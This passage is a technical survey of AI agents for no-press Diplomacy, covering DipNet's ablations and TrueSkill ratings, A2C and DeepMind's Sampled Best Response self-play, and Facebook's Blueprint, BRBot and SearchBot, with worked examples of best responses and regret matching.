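Paquette and colleagues tested which parts of the network mattered by training versions with parts removed, a procedure called ablation. The "support" columns show how often each version correctly predicted a support order given to the first unit in the sequence and to the 16th, working from its own earlier predictions.

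| Version | One order, given the real earlier ones | One order, given its own earlier ones | Full action, given the real earlier orders | Support, 1st unit | Support, 16th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 61.3% | 47.5% | 23.5% | 40.3% | 32.2% |
| Without FiLM (power and season) | 60.7% | 47.0% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Without the previous orders | 60.3% | 45.6% | 22.9% | 38.5% | 25.9% |
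| With an average of all locations in place of the unit's own | 59.9% | 46.2% | 23.2% | 39.1% | 27.9% |
| Without the board | 47.8% | 26.5% | 14.7% | – | – |
| Untrained, with masking only | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% | – | – |

Removing any single part other than the board makes little difference to overall accuracy. Removing the previous orders, which are DipNet's only evidence of who is allied with whom, lowers it by one percentage point. The differences are larger for support orders late in the sequence, where removing the previous orders lowers accuracy by over six points. Paquette and colleagues conclude that their design helps DipNet coordinate many units. That seems right, but a power has a 16th unit only when it is within two centres of winning, so the last column describes a rare situation.

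The version without the board predicted a surprisingly high share of orders correctly, almost half, from little more than the legal options and the player's other orders. The list of legal orders reveals something about the position, such as where a beaten unit can retreat. Even so, much of what people do in Diplomacy seems to be routine, and many of a network's correct predictions can be of moves that don't decide games.

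A model that predicts human orders better doesn't necessarily play better. Anthony and colleagues improved DipNet's design in several steps and tested each version in 1v6 games. One version predicted 62.0% of orders in no-press games and scored 17.7% against six copies of an imitation-trained DipNet. The next predicted 62.5% but scored only 13.3%. Anthony and colleagues suspect that the later version had become better at imitating players who abandon their games.

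### Games against the older programs

Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet in 1v6 games against four programs. One chose legal orders at random, and another, GreedyBot, took neighbouring centres but could not support an attack. The other two were DumbBot and Albert 6.0. The table shows how the single player's games ended. "Led" means it had the most centres without winning outright.

| One player | Six opponents | Won | Led | Survived | Eliminated | Games |
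|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Random | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,000 |
| DipNet | GreedyBot | 97.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1,000 |
| DipNet | DumbBot | 74.8% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 950 |
| DipNet | Albert | 28.9% | 5.3% | 42.8% | 23.1% | 208 |
| Random | DipNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 1,000 |
| GreedyBot | DipNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1,000 |
| DumbBot | DipNet | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 950 |
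| Albert | DipNet | 5.8% | 0.4% | 12.6% | 81.3% | 278 |

DipNet imitated human players and never looked ahead, yet it beat Albert, a program whose author had refined its calculations for years. One DipNet playing against six Alberts won twice as often as an equally good player would on average, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 16 of 278 games. The number of games is modest, but the gap is far too large to be luck, and it appears in both setups.

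This result doesn't show that DipNet could match good human players. People won 55% of their games in van Hal's 2009 challenge, but the results aren't directly comparable because those players faced an older version of Albert and had time to learn how it played. The Alberts eliminated DipNet in almost a quarter of its games, which suggests that it had plenty of room to improve.

### The TrueSkill ratings

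In a 1v6 game, an agent meets only one kind of opponent. Paquette and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament of 1,378 games, picking a program at random for each of the seven powers. They rated the programs with TrueSkill.

TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. After each game, it raises the estimates of players who finished higher than expected and lowers the others. Surprising results change the estimates more. The uncertainty shrinks as games accumulate, and in this tournament it fell from 8.33 to 0.64.

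The system needs a finishing order, so Paquette and colleagues ranked eliminated players by how long they had lasted and survivors by their number of centres. The first power to be eliminated came seventh. The ratings were:

| Program | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 28.1 |
| DipNet RL, trained further by self-play | 27.4 |
| Albert 6.0 | 24.5 |
| GreedyBot | 20.9 |
| Random | 19.7 |
| DumbBot | 19.2 |

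Under TrueSkill's default settings, which Paquette and colleagues used, DipNet's 3.6-point lead over Albert means it should finish ahead in roughly 73% of games. This agrees with the 1v6 results.

Oddly, DumbBot has a lower rating than a program that moves at random. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty, but a program that can coordinate attacks ought to be clearly ahead. Part of the reason may be that the ranking rewards finishing positions, not how decisively a player won. Finishing third instead of fourth improves a player's rating even if another player has taken 18 centres, although under the game's rules both have lost. The ratings are therefore better evidence that DipNet and Albert outclass the simpler programs than of how those programs compare with one another.

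### Training by self-play

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play, using a method called A2C (advantage actor-critic). The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a value function, which they had first trained on the human games. The method changes the policy's weights in proportion to:

(change in weights that makes the action more likely) × (result of the action − result the critic expected)

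If France attacks Germany and does better than the critic predicted, the attack becomes more likely in similar positions, and it becomes less likely if France does worse. The program scored each action by adding the rewards over the next 15 steps to the critic's estimate of later rewards.

The reward was the average of two parts. One part gave a point for each centre gained and took one away for each centre lost, counted after every phase so that the program didn't have to wait until winter for feedback. The other part came at the end of the game. A sole winner got 34 points, and players in a draw split 34 points in proportion to their centres. If every centre is owned, a power with 17 centres gets 17 points for a draw, but 34 if it takes one more centre and wins.

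Training lasted about 20,000 updates, or roughly a million steps. The resulting agent, DipNet RL, had a slightly lower TrueSkill rating than the original, 27.4 against 28.1. Paquette and colleagues consider this difference insignificant, and it is about the size of the uncertainty in the ratings. By TrueSkill's formula, the original would finish ahead in about 55% of games.

The 1v6 games seem to favour DipNet RL. It won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the original. In the reverse match, the original won only 6.2% and was eliminated in 52.1%. Reviewers of the paper warned against drawing strong conclusions from these results. DipNet RL had started as a copy of the original, so it had trained against its opponent's style of play. Programs trained by self-play can also learn to collude with their own copies without any explicit agreement. Six copies of DipNet RL may work together so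 well that any outsider struggles, even one that plays equally well in games with a mix of programs.

The outcome is consistent with that explanation. An equally strong player would win one game in seven at most, and fewer if some games had no winner, so 14.0% doesn't show that a lone DipNet RL is much better than the players around it. The striking figure is the 6.2%, from games in which DipNet RL played alongside five copies of itself. Later tests of the two programs, by Anthony and colleagues and by Gray and colleagues, were similarly lopsided.

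More training would probably not have been enough. Anthony and colleagues ran a version of A2C that started from their own imitation policy and rewarded only the final result. The agent's score against six copies of that policy rose for about three million steps and then gradually fell. It peaked at 18.7%, a small improvement over the 14.3% that a seventh copy would average. They concluded, as Paquette and colleagues had, that the method did not significantly improve the agent.

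### Did self-play make DipNet less cooperative?

Paquette and colleagues think the most interesting difference between the two programs is how they treat other powers. They had each program play 1,000 games against copies of itself and calculated the same support ratios they had measured in human games.

| Players | Cross-power support ratio | Effective ratio | Effective cross-power supports per 1,000 supports |
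|---|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DipNet | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet RL | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |
| DipNet without the previous orders | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5 |
| DipNet without FiLM | 6.7% | 7.9% | 5 |
| DipNet without the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 1 |

*No Press Diplomacy: Modeling Multi-Agent Gameplay* suggests that DipNet learned from people how to coordinate supports, and that self-play eroded this skill. After self-play, DipNet RL supports other powers more often, but only 5.3% of those supports make a difference, compared with 10.2% for the original. The paper notes that similar learning methods also fail to discover cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

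The effective ratio alone is weak evidence for this. DipNet's ratio is higher than people's, yet it would be strange to conclude that it cooperates better than the players it copied. One reviewer suggested that people's ratio is low partly because they use unneeded supports as signals. The number of effective supports per 1,000, in the last column, is better evidence. It would have stayed the same if DipNet RL had only added useless supports, but it fell by more than a third.

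Anthony and colleagues obtained a partly different result for A2C in their own comparison. They counted a support as successful if the other power made the matching move, whether or not the move needed help. By this standard, the A2C agent supported other powers less often than the imitation agent, but a higher proportion of its supports succeeded. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers define a useful support.

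They also used a measure that doesn't depend on supports. Each turn, they checked every pair of powers close enough to attack each other, and counted the pair as at peace if neither had intruded on the other's units or centres. A2C reduced the share of pairs at peace, and peace on one turn became a weaker predictor of peace on the next. This is better evidence for Paquette and colleagues' conclusion than their own ratios, which miss any cooperation that doesn't involve support orders.

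## Blueprint and BRBot, 2020: better imitation, and a best response to it

In June 2020, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found a form of self-play that did improve on imitation. A2C makes an action more or less likely based on the results that followed it. DeepMind's method compares several actions on every turn of a training game, plays the best one, and then trains a network to make the same choice without the comparison.

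Four months later, Gray and colleagues at Facebook made a similar comparison while playing, not just in training. They needed good predictions of human play for this, so they first built a better imitator, Blueprint. One of the two agents they built on it, BRBot, picks the action that does best if everyone else plays like Blueprint. (A 2022 agent also called BRBot is a different program.)

### Sampled Best Response

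To find an exact best response, a program would have to compare all its possible actions, now and on every later turn, against everything its opponents might do. Anthony and colleagues' shortcut, Sampled Best Response (SBR), changes only the current turn's action, considers a small number of candidates, and tests them against a few samples of the other players' orders. It needs a *base policy* to predict the opponents, a *candidate policy* to suggest actions, and a value function. For one player on one turn, it works like this:

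1. Draw several sets of orders for the other six players from the base policy.
2. Draw several candidate actions for the player from the candidate policy.
3. Work out the position that each candidate would lead to against each set of orders, and estimate its value.
4. Average the estimates for each candidate, and play the candidate with the highest average.

If b₁ to b_B are the B sampled sets of orders, and v is the estimated value of the resulting position, the value of a candidate c is:

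Q(c) = [v(c, b₁) + v(c, b₂) + … + v(c, b_B)] / B

In training, the researchers used two sets of opponents' orders and 16 candidates, so the program evaluated 32 positions for each player on each turn.

Suppose Turkey is deciding where to send its fleet from Ankara on the first turn, and the two samples differ only in what Russia does with its southern fleet. The values are made up. A value of 0.16 means an expected score of 16%.

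| Turkey's fleet | Russia moves to the Black Sea | Russia moves to Rumania | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Constantinople | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

SBR sends the fleet to the Black Sea. Both candidates need to face the same samples. If the program had tried the Black Sea only against the first Russian move (0.16) and Constantinople only against the second (0.17), an unlucky draw would have made it choose the worse action.

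Anthony and colleagues used SBR's output as a step in training, not as a finished agent, because a best response can do badly against other opponents.

### Training on the search's choices

Training starts with a policy and a value function that imitate human games. SBR then chooses the orders for all seven players in many new games. The researchers train the policy to predict SBR's choices and the value function to predict the results, as they had with the human games. The updated network gives SBR better candidates and estimates, and the process, generally called policy iteration, repeats.

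Anthony and colleagues started from the version of their network that predicted human orders best, rather than the one that scored highest in games, because every round of training depends on imitating SBR accurately.

They also had to decide how to reward a draw, because the agents can't agree to one. After the second game year, each training game had a 5% chance of ending each year. A win was worth 1. If the game ended by chance, each player's reward was its share of the centres, so an agent in a hopeless position still had a reason to hold on to its last few centres.

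Repeated best responses can go round in circles. Anthony and colleagues studied this in Colonel Blotto, a much smaller game in which players secretly divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. With ten coins and three fields, a 4-4-2 split loses to 5-5-0, which loses to 6-3-1, which loses to 4-4-2. A program that always responds to the last strategy it saw could follow this circle forever without improving.

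A classic remedy is *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of the opponents' past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the players' strategies approaches an equilibrium. With more players, the guarantee is weaker. Anthony and colleagues proved that an idealized version leads to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one action while the others played as before.

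They trained three kinds of agent:

- **Iterated Best Response (IBR)** responds to the latest network only.
- **Fictitious Play Policy Iteration 1 (FPPI-1)** trains one network to represent the average of all the best responses so far. Before each training game, the program picks a round of training at random and plays the best response from that round.
- **Fictitious Play Policy Iteration 2 (FPPI-2)** trains the network on the newest best response only. To predict the opponents, the program picks one of the earlier networks at random and lets it choose the orders for all of them.

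FPPI-1 has two weaknesses. It keeps copying old best responses after the program has found better ones, and it doesn't preserve which players' strategies occurred together. Its network predicts each player separately, so if Austria and Italy were at peace in one round of training and at war in another, it may combine a peaceful Austria with a warlike Italy, which happened in neither round. FPPI-2 avoids this second problem by taking all the opponents from the same saved network.

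IBR worked better than the theory suggested. In Colonel Blotto, it made no progress with exact best responses, but with SBR it came about as close to equilibrium in most tests as the methods based on fictitious play. SBR's small samples make it somewhat unpredictable, so a network trained on many of its choices learns to vary its play. The researchers also found little sign of circling in Diplomacy. When they played networks from different stages of the same training run against one another in 1v6 games, nearly every network beat all the earlier ones.

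### One FPPI-2 scores 19.4%, and one DipNet 0.8%

Anthony and colleagues tested the agents at a low *temperature* of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly an agent chooses. A program applies a temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If an agent gives two orders probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become 69% and 31% at a temperature of 0.5, and 98% and 2% at 0.1.

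The scores follow the paper's own rule that the survivors of an unfinished game get equal shares. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times and averaged the results.

| Agent | Its score against six DipNets | DipNet's score against six of it |
|---|---|---|
| Their imitation network, before self-play | 12.6% | 16.3% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 0.8% |

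All three kinds of self-play improved on imitation. Anthony and colleagues call FPPI-2 their strongest method. FPPI-1 and IBR did better than FPPI-2 against DipNet, although the paper states that FPPI-2 has the best score against every opponent. FPPI-2 did better in games against the other trained agents. One FPPI-2 averaged 22.4% against six FPPI-1s, while one FPPI-1 averaged 4.5% against six FPPI-2s.

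The two results for FPPI-2 suggest very different levels of strength. One FPPI-2 playing six DipNets scores about five points more than a seventh DipNet would, a solid but modest gain, while one DipNet playing six FPPI-2s almost never scores anything. As with DipNet RL, this may be partly because the six copies have learned to cooperate with one another. The scoring rule may also play a part, because an FPPI-2 with 15 centres gets no more than a DipNet with one if the game ends in deadlock.

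### Is FPPI-2 stronger than DipNet, or only good at beating it?

A reviewer of Anthony and colleagues' paper thought the comparison with DipNet could be misleading. The first round of training computes a best response to a network that imitates the same human games as DipNet. That response should beat DipNet even if it isn't a better player in general, just as always choosing paper beats a player who favours rock. Later rounds respond to newer networks, but they might stay close to a strategy that works well against DipNet.

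The reviewer suggested games against Albert, because its author had developed it independently of the human records. Anthony and colleagues ran them, and the reviewer agreed that the results "convincingly show that this agent is stronger than DipNet". NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper but asked for the final version to explain that training begins with what is in effect a best response to the baseline.

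Another experiment bears on the reviewer's concern, and its result was unexpected. In the agents described so far, SBR took half its candidates from the original human-imitation policy and half from networks produced by training. Anthony and colleagues also trained agents with other mixtures. The table averages over several training methods for each mixture, and the last column gives the score against a varied group of DeepMind's own trained agents.

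| Source of SBR's candidates | Score against six DipNets | DipNet's score against six of them | Score against six trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation only | 25.5% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Half human imitation, half latest network | 21.4% | 1.5% | 15.5% |
| Latest network only | 13.7% | 1.6% | 14.4% |

Without human candidates, the agents learned to do well against one another but did no better against six DipNets than a seventh DipNet would. The versions of IBR and FPPI-2 trained this way averaged 14.3% and 13.2%. The researchers suggest that human candidates keep the agents' play closer to DipNet's, and so still compatible with a group of DipNets.

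DipNet imitates people, so these figures suggest that the same problem may arise in games against people. An agent can improve steadily on the measures used in its training and still do no better against players with different habits. When the agents trained on their own, their play moved away from DipNet's, although the reviewer had worried that they might be too well adapted to it.

Self-play also made the agents less likely than the imitation network to support another power's unit where it stood, and more likely to support its moves. Fewer pairs of neighbouring powers were at peace on any given turn. But peace on one turn predicted peace on the next about as well as it had for the imitation network, which was not the case under A2C. The agents apparently fought more without becoming less reliable towards the powers they left alone.

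### The same search with a human value function

SBR can also choose orders during a game, and Anthony and colleagues tried this with larger samples than in training. When they added it to a trained FPPI-2 network, the combination averaged 35.0% against six FPPI-2 networks from other training runs. In a later review of this work, Bakhtin and colleagues also consider the trained policy weaker than agents that search while they play, though stronger than pure imitation, both alone and in the majority.

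Yet when Anthony and colleagues added SBR to the original human-imitation network, it hardly helped. The resulting agent averaged 15.8% against six copies of the original network and 12.5% against six DipNets, while a lone DipNet averaged 38.6% against six copies of the SBR agent. The researchers suspect the value function, which was trained on human games and may have been inaccurate for the positions that arise when programs play each other.

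This evidence made a one-turn search on top of human imitation look unpromising. A few months later, Gray and colleagues tried a similar search with a better imitator and a different way of estimating values, and it worked very well.

### The games Blueprint learned from

Blueprint learned from 46,148 games, less than a third as many as Paquette and colleagues collected. Blueprint's games all came from the website webDiplomacy, which supplied two pieces of information that DipNet lacked.

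The site identified each game as no-press or full-press, and Gray and colleagues gave the network this information as an input, as a reviewer of the DipNet paper had suggested. Blueprint can therefore learn tactics from full-press games without having to predict that a no-press player will be as well coordinated as one who has just exchanged messages with an ally.

The site also provided an anonymous number for each player, which allowed the researchers to rate the players and train the policy only on the orders of those with above-average ratings. They looked at every pair of players in a game in which player i did better than player j, and chose the ratings s that minimize:

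sum over all pairs of −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + λ|s|

The function σ turns a difference in ratings into a probability. Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of doing better than the other, and a player one point ahead has a 73% chance. The sum grows when a low-rated player beats a high-rated one, so minimizing it fits the ratings to the results. The last term keeps ratings from becoming extreme when a player has played only a few games. Gray and colleagues found these ratings more plausible than those from TrueSkill or Elo, the system used in chess.

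Other researchers had instead filtered by result. Anthony and colleagues trained their policy only on powers that finished with at least seven centres, and Gray and colleagues say DipNet used the same rule. This makes opponents harder to predict, because in most games several of them are losing. A good player who is down to two centres may defend them, help one attacker against another, or take revenge, and a network trained without losing players has no examples of which is likely. Blueprint also learned from strong players in weak positions.

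The rating filter has a similar drawback, which the researchers don't discuss. About half the opponents in an ordinary online game are presumably below average, and Blueprint was not trained on such players' orders. It may therefore predict better orders than they actually give.

### Changes to the network

Blueprint keeps DipNet's overall plan, in which layers pass information between neighbouring locations and an LSTM writes the orders one at a time. Gray and colleagues made several changes:

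**Previous orders.** DipNet's input includes a hand-designed summary of who supported whom on the last turn. Like Anthony and colleagues, Gray and colleagues replaced this summary with the board state from the last movement phase and a set of learned numbers for each order since then. The network can learn what the orders indicate about alliances.

In winter, a player may build in several places, and it doesn't matter which build they write down first. A network that outputs orders one at a time still has to learn an arbitrary sequence. There are only 170 combinations of builds on the whole map, so Blueprint treats each combination as a single order.

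**Layers.** A DipNet block always mixes a location's numbers with those of its neighbours. Blueprint's layers also have a path that processes each location's own numbers separately:

new x = Dropout(ReLU(BatchNorm(GraphConv(x) + Lx))) + x

GraphConv is the mixing step, and L is a table of learned weights for the separate path. This path lets the network do more calculations about Paris without mixing its numbers with those of Burgundy and Picardy. Dropout sets 40% of the numbers to zero at random during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

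DipNet processes the current board and the previous orders separately and joins the results at the end. Blueprint joins them after eight layers and processes them together for another eight, which gives it more opportunity to relate what is happening in a province to what happened there last turn.

**Describing orders by their parts.** Many possible orders are rare in the training games. DipNet learns each one separately, so what it learns about supporting a move from Munich to Burgundy tells it little about supporting one from the Ruhr to Burgundy. In Blueprint, an order's score before the program turns scores into probabilities is:

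score of order o = x · (e_o + A f_o)

Here x is the network's encoding of the unit, and e_o is a set of numbers learned for that one order, as in DipNet. The new part is f_o, which describes the type of order and the situation in the provinces it involves, and A is a table of learned weights. Even if the training data has few examples of an army in Paris supporting a move from the Ruhr to Burgundy, Blueprint can use what it learned from other supports, along with the current state of both provinces.

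Blueprint also has a **value head**, an extra output that estimates each of the seven players' final sum-of-squares scores. It takes the 240 numbers the network calculates for each of the 81 locations, 19,440 in total, and turns them into seven estimates that always add up to 100%. Blueprint doesn't need these estimates to choose its orders, but the search agents built on it do.

### What each change was worth

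Gray and colleagues measured how well each version predicted people's orders and how it scored against six DipNets. Each row's network includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Orders predicted correctly | Score at temperature 0.5 | Score at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 60.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Combined builds, and dropout | 62.0% | – | – |
| Previous board and orders as input | 62.4% | 15.0% | 19.8% |
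| Trained on webDiplomacy games only | 61.3% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| Orders described by their parts | 62.0% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| Separate path in each layer | 62.4% | 18.3% | 20.5% |
| Past and present joined earlier (Blueprint) | 62.9% | 19.9% | 20.2% |

DipNet's accuracy is slightly lower here than the 61.3% that Paquette and colleagues reported because Gray and colleagues count a combination of builds as one order.

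The first three accuracy figures aren't comparable with the last four, because the orders that the network had to predict changed when the researchers switched to the webDiplomacy games. The rise from 60.5% to 62.9% is therefore not one continuous improvement. The researchers' changes added 1.9 percentage points within the first group and 1.6 within the second.

At a temperature of 0.5, the scores rise as the changes accumulate, and the switch to better data contributes the most. At 0.1, almost all of the improvement appears by the third row, and the later differences are too small to mean much, since the final score is 20.2% ± 1.3 points. This is possibly because an agent at a low temperature nearly always plays its most likely orders. Careful selection of players and a better design may mostly reduce the probability of bad orders that such an agent would rarely play anyway.

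Blueprint's 20.2% is close to FPPI-2's 19.4%, but the scores come from different scoring rules, and the agents are not equally strong. In the reverse match, one DipNet averages 11.6% against six Blueprints, compared with 0.8% against six FPPI-2s. Blueprint is a somewhat improved version of DipNet, and Gray and colleagues valued it mainly for predicting what the other players would do.

Blueprint also predicts human players' lapses. Gray and colleagues list its probabilities for eight possible first-turn actions for each power. Blueprint gives every power a 3% to 4% chance of ordering all its units to hold. This wastes a whole turn, and it probably comes from people who joined a game and forgot to send in their orders.

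### How BRBot chooses an action

BRBot starts with a shortlist of the actions for its power that have the highest probability under Blueprint. Gray and colleagues usually allowed five actions per unit, so France's three units give it 15 to choose from on the first turn, and a power with ten units has 50, out of trillions of possible actions.

For each action on the list, BRBot assumes that the other six players will choose their orders as Blueprint would. It plays out the turn, and then lets Blueprint choose the orders of all seven powers for another two or three movement phases. Only then does it use the value head to estimate its final score. It averages these estimates over the different things the opponents might do, and plays the action with the highest average:

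BRBot's action = the a on the shortlist that maximizes the average of V(a, others' orders), with the others' orders drawn from Blueprint

The calculation has a lot in common with SBR:

| | SBR in DeepMind's training | BRBot (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of opponents | Latest or earlier trained network | Blueprint |
| Actions considered | 16, drawn at random | Usually five per unit, the likeliest |
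| When it estimates the value | Right after the turn | After two or three more movement phases |
| Purpose | Producing games to learn from | Choosing orders during play |

The short continuation may explain why BRBot works so much better than Anthony and colleagues' SBR with a human value function. BRBot averages 67.3% against six DipNets, while SBR averaged 12.5%. For example, if a French army reaches a province next to an undefended German centre in spring, a value function applied right away must estimate whether France will take the centre. If the program first plays on through the autumn, the resulting board already shows whether France took it.

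The value functions also differ. Anthony and colleagues' human value function treats every survivor of a draw alike, so its estimate may hardly change when a player gains a centre. Blueprint's value head predicts sum-of-squares scores, which reward each extra centre. The two searches differ in several other ways, and neither team tested which difference matters most.

BRBot needs no more knowledge of Diplomacy than Blueprint, and no further training. It improves on Blueprint because it uses the human games only to suggest actions. Blueprint plays a bad action about as often as people do, while BRBot estimates that the action will score poorly and picks another. For example, France's shortlist can include the all-hold opening, but BRBot will never play it as long as the estimates are roughly right.

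BRBot's estimates are based on Blueprint playing BRBot's power on later turns, when in fact BRBot will search again. BRBot therefore probably undervalues complicated positions that it would handle better than Blueprint.

### A best response over Burgundy

An invented example shows how BRBot decides, and what it can miss. France again wants to move its army in Paris to Burgundy, which Germany can contest from Munich. If Marseille supports the move, it succeeds whatever Germany does, and France's expected score is 0.17. If Marseille goes to Spain instead, France does better when Munich holds and worse when Munich also moves to Burgundy and causes a bounce:

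| France's action | Munich holds | Munich contests Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Supported move | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Unsupported move | 0.22 | 0.12 |

If Blueprint predicts that Germany will contest Burgundy 40% of the time, the unsupported move is worth:

0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.132 + 0.048 = 0.18

This is more than 0.17, so BRBot plays the unsupported move every time it reaches this position, even though the advantage is only 0.01. A person might support the move in some games and not in others, and Blueprint would copy that mixture. On the real opening turn, Blueprint gives a supported move from Paris to Burgundy about 52% of the probability it assigns to France's eight listed actions, and gives an unsupported one 23%.

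The answer depends entirely on the prediction about Germany:

| How often Germany contests | Value of the unsupported move | Value of the supported move | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | Unsupported |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.17 | Unsupported |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | Either |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.17 | Supported |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.17 | Supported |

For the real opening, Blueprint gives Munich's move to Burgundy a probability of about 27%, again among eight listed actions. With the invented values, that would make the unsupported move worth about 0.19. BRBot is right to take the risk against players who behave like Blueprint.

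Suppose that Germany contests Burgundy 80% of the time. The unsupported move is then worth only 0.14, which is 0.03 less than the safe move, but BRBot still plays it because it predicts that Germany will contest Burgundy only 40% of the time. BRBot cannot correct this mistake in later games because it always uses the same Blueprint to predict its opponents.

Germany also has a reason to contest Burgundy more often against BRBot than against a person. People playing France often support the move to Burgundy, and then a German army sent there achieves nothing. This is part of the reason that people playing Germany contest it so rarely, and Blueprint has learned the habit from them. BRBot's best response to that habit is to move to Burgundy without support, which means that contesting the move always works. A German player who notices the pattern should contest it every time, and France's expected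 score then falls to 0.12.

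## SearchBot, 2020: computing an equilibrium on every turn

Gray and colleagues designed SearchBot to be harder to exploit than BRBot, which would keep making its unsupported move to Burgundy no matter how often Germany contested it. SearchBot uses BRBot's shortlists and its method of estimating scores, but it searches over the actions of all seven players, while BRBot searches only over its own. In the search, if France stops supporting its move to Burgundy, Germany begins to contest the province, which makes support more attractive to France again.

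### Turning one turn into a small game

On each turn, SearchBot sets up a simplified game that lasts only that turn. A power with k units can choose only among its M × k most likely actions under Blueprint, where M is usually 5. At the start of the game, Russia therefore has 20 candidate actions and each of the other powers has 15.

The small game ends once all seven players have chosen, and each receives a score. SearchBot estimates these scores as BRBot does, by letting Blueprint play on for two or three movement phases (at a temperature of 0.75) and then using the value head's prediction.

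In poker, a program that assumes only one way of playing after its search ends can become easy to exploit. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and the second then replies. If a program assumes that the second player picks at random, every choice looks equally good for the first player, so the program may play rock every time. The second player can then switch to paper. Pluribus, their program for six-player poker, avoids this by letting each player choose among four ways of continuing after the search ends.

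Diplomacy players reveal their orders at the end of each turn, so they all know the position they continue from. With no hidden choices to account for, SearchBot can assign one value to each position. That value may still be wrong, since people won't always continue as Blueprint would. Even an exact equilibrium of the one-turn game is therefore not an equilibrium of Diplomacy as a whole.

### Regret matching

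SearchBot looks for an equilibrium by simulating the one-turn game hundreds or thousands of times. For each player's candidate actions, it keeps a running total called *regret*. This is how much more the player would have scored so far by always choosing that action than by following its changing policy. All regrets start at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Give each player's actions probabilities in proportion to their regrets, counting negative regrets as zero. If a player has no positive regrets, all its actions are equally likely.
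2. Draw one action for each player from these probabilities.
3. Calculate what each player would have scored with each of its candidates against the other six players' drawn actions, and update the regrets.

If Rᵢ(a) is player i's regret for action a, the probability of that action is:

pᵢ(a) = max(0, Rᵢ(a)) / [sum over all candidates a′ of max(0, Rᵢ(a′))]

The update is:

new Rᵢ(a) = Rᵢ(a) + vᵢ(a, others) − [sum over all candidates a′ of pᵢ(a′) × vᵢ(a′, others)]

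Here "others" means the actions drawn for the other six players, and vᵢ is player i's estimated score. The sum in the second formula is the average score the player's current policy would get against those same actions. An action's regret rises if it would have scored above that average and falls if it would have scored below it.

Drawing actions at random greatly reduces the computation. On the opening turn, the players' candidates can be combined in 15⁶ × 20 ways, or about 228 million, and ordinary regret matching would evaluate all of them in every round. The sampled version tests each player's candidates against a single set of opposing orders, which takes only 6 × 15 + 20 = 110 evaluations.

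### Two rounds over Burgundy

The France–Germany example needs scores for Germany too. These are again invented:

| | Munich holds | Munich contests Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Supported move | France 0.17, Germany 0.15 | France 0.17, Germany 0.13 |
| Unsupported move | France 0.22, Germany 0.12 | France 0.12, Germany 0.17 |

Contesting a supported move wastes Germany's turn, while contesting an unsupported one keeps France out.

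In round 1, all regrets are zero, so each player gives both actions a probability of 50%. Suppose the program draws the unsupported move for France and a hold for Germany. Against a hold, France would score 0.17 with support and 0.22 without, an average of 0.195 under its current policy. Its regrets become:

- Supported: 0 + 0.17 − 0.195 = −0.025
- Unsupported: 0 + 0.22 − 0.195 = +0.025

Against an unsupported move, Germany would score 0.12 by holding and 0.17 by contesting, an average of 0.145. Its regrets become −0.025 for holding and +0.025 for contesting.

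Each player now has one action with positive regret, so in round 2 France always moves without support and Germany always contests. France's policy scores 0.12, while support would have scored 0.17:

- Supported: −0.025 + 0.17 − 0.12 = +0.025
- Unsupported: +0.025 + 0.12 − 0.12 = +0.025

Germany's policy scores 0.17 and holding would have scored 0.12, so Germany's regret for holding falls to −0.075. Its regret for contesting stays at +0.025.

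| | France supports | France doesn't | Germany holds | Germany contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after round 1 | −0.025 | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Regret after round 2 | +0.025 | +0.025 | −0.075 | +0.025 |
| Probability in round 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

France has started to support its move again because Germany began to contest it. If France supports often enough in later rounds, Germany will go back to holding. The policies keep swinging, but their averages over many rounds converge.

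### The equilibrium of the example

In equilibrium, each player mixes its actions so that the other has nothing to gain by switching. Let q be the probability that Germany contests. France does equally well with and without support when:

0.22 × (1 − q) + 0.12 × q = 0.17, so q = 1/2

Let p be the probability that France moves without support. Germany does equally well by contesting and holding when:

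0.13 × (1 − p) + 0.17 × p = 0.15 × (1 − p) + 0.12 × p, so p = 2/7

Germany therefore contests half the time, and France moves without support 2/7 of the time (about 29%). France averages 0.17 and Germany about 0.141.

The next table compares this policy for France with BRBot's, which never supports the move:

| How often Germany contests | BRBot's policy | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as BRBot predicts | 0.180 | 0.173 |
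| 50% | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 80% | 0.140 | 0.161 |
| 100% | 0.120 | 0.156 |

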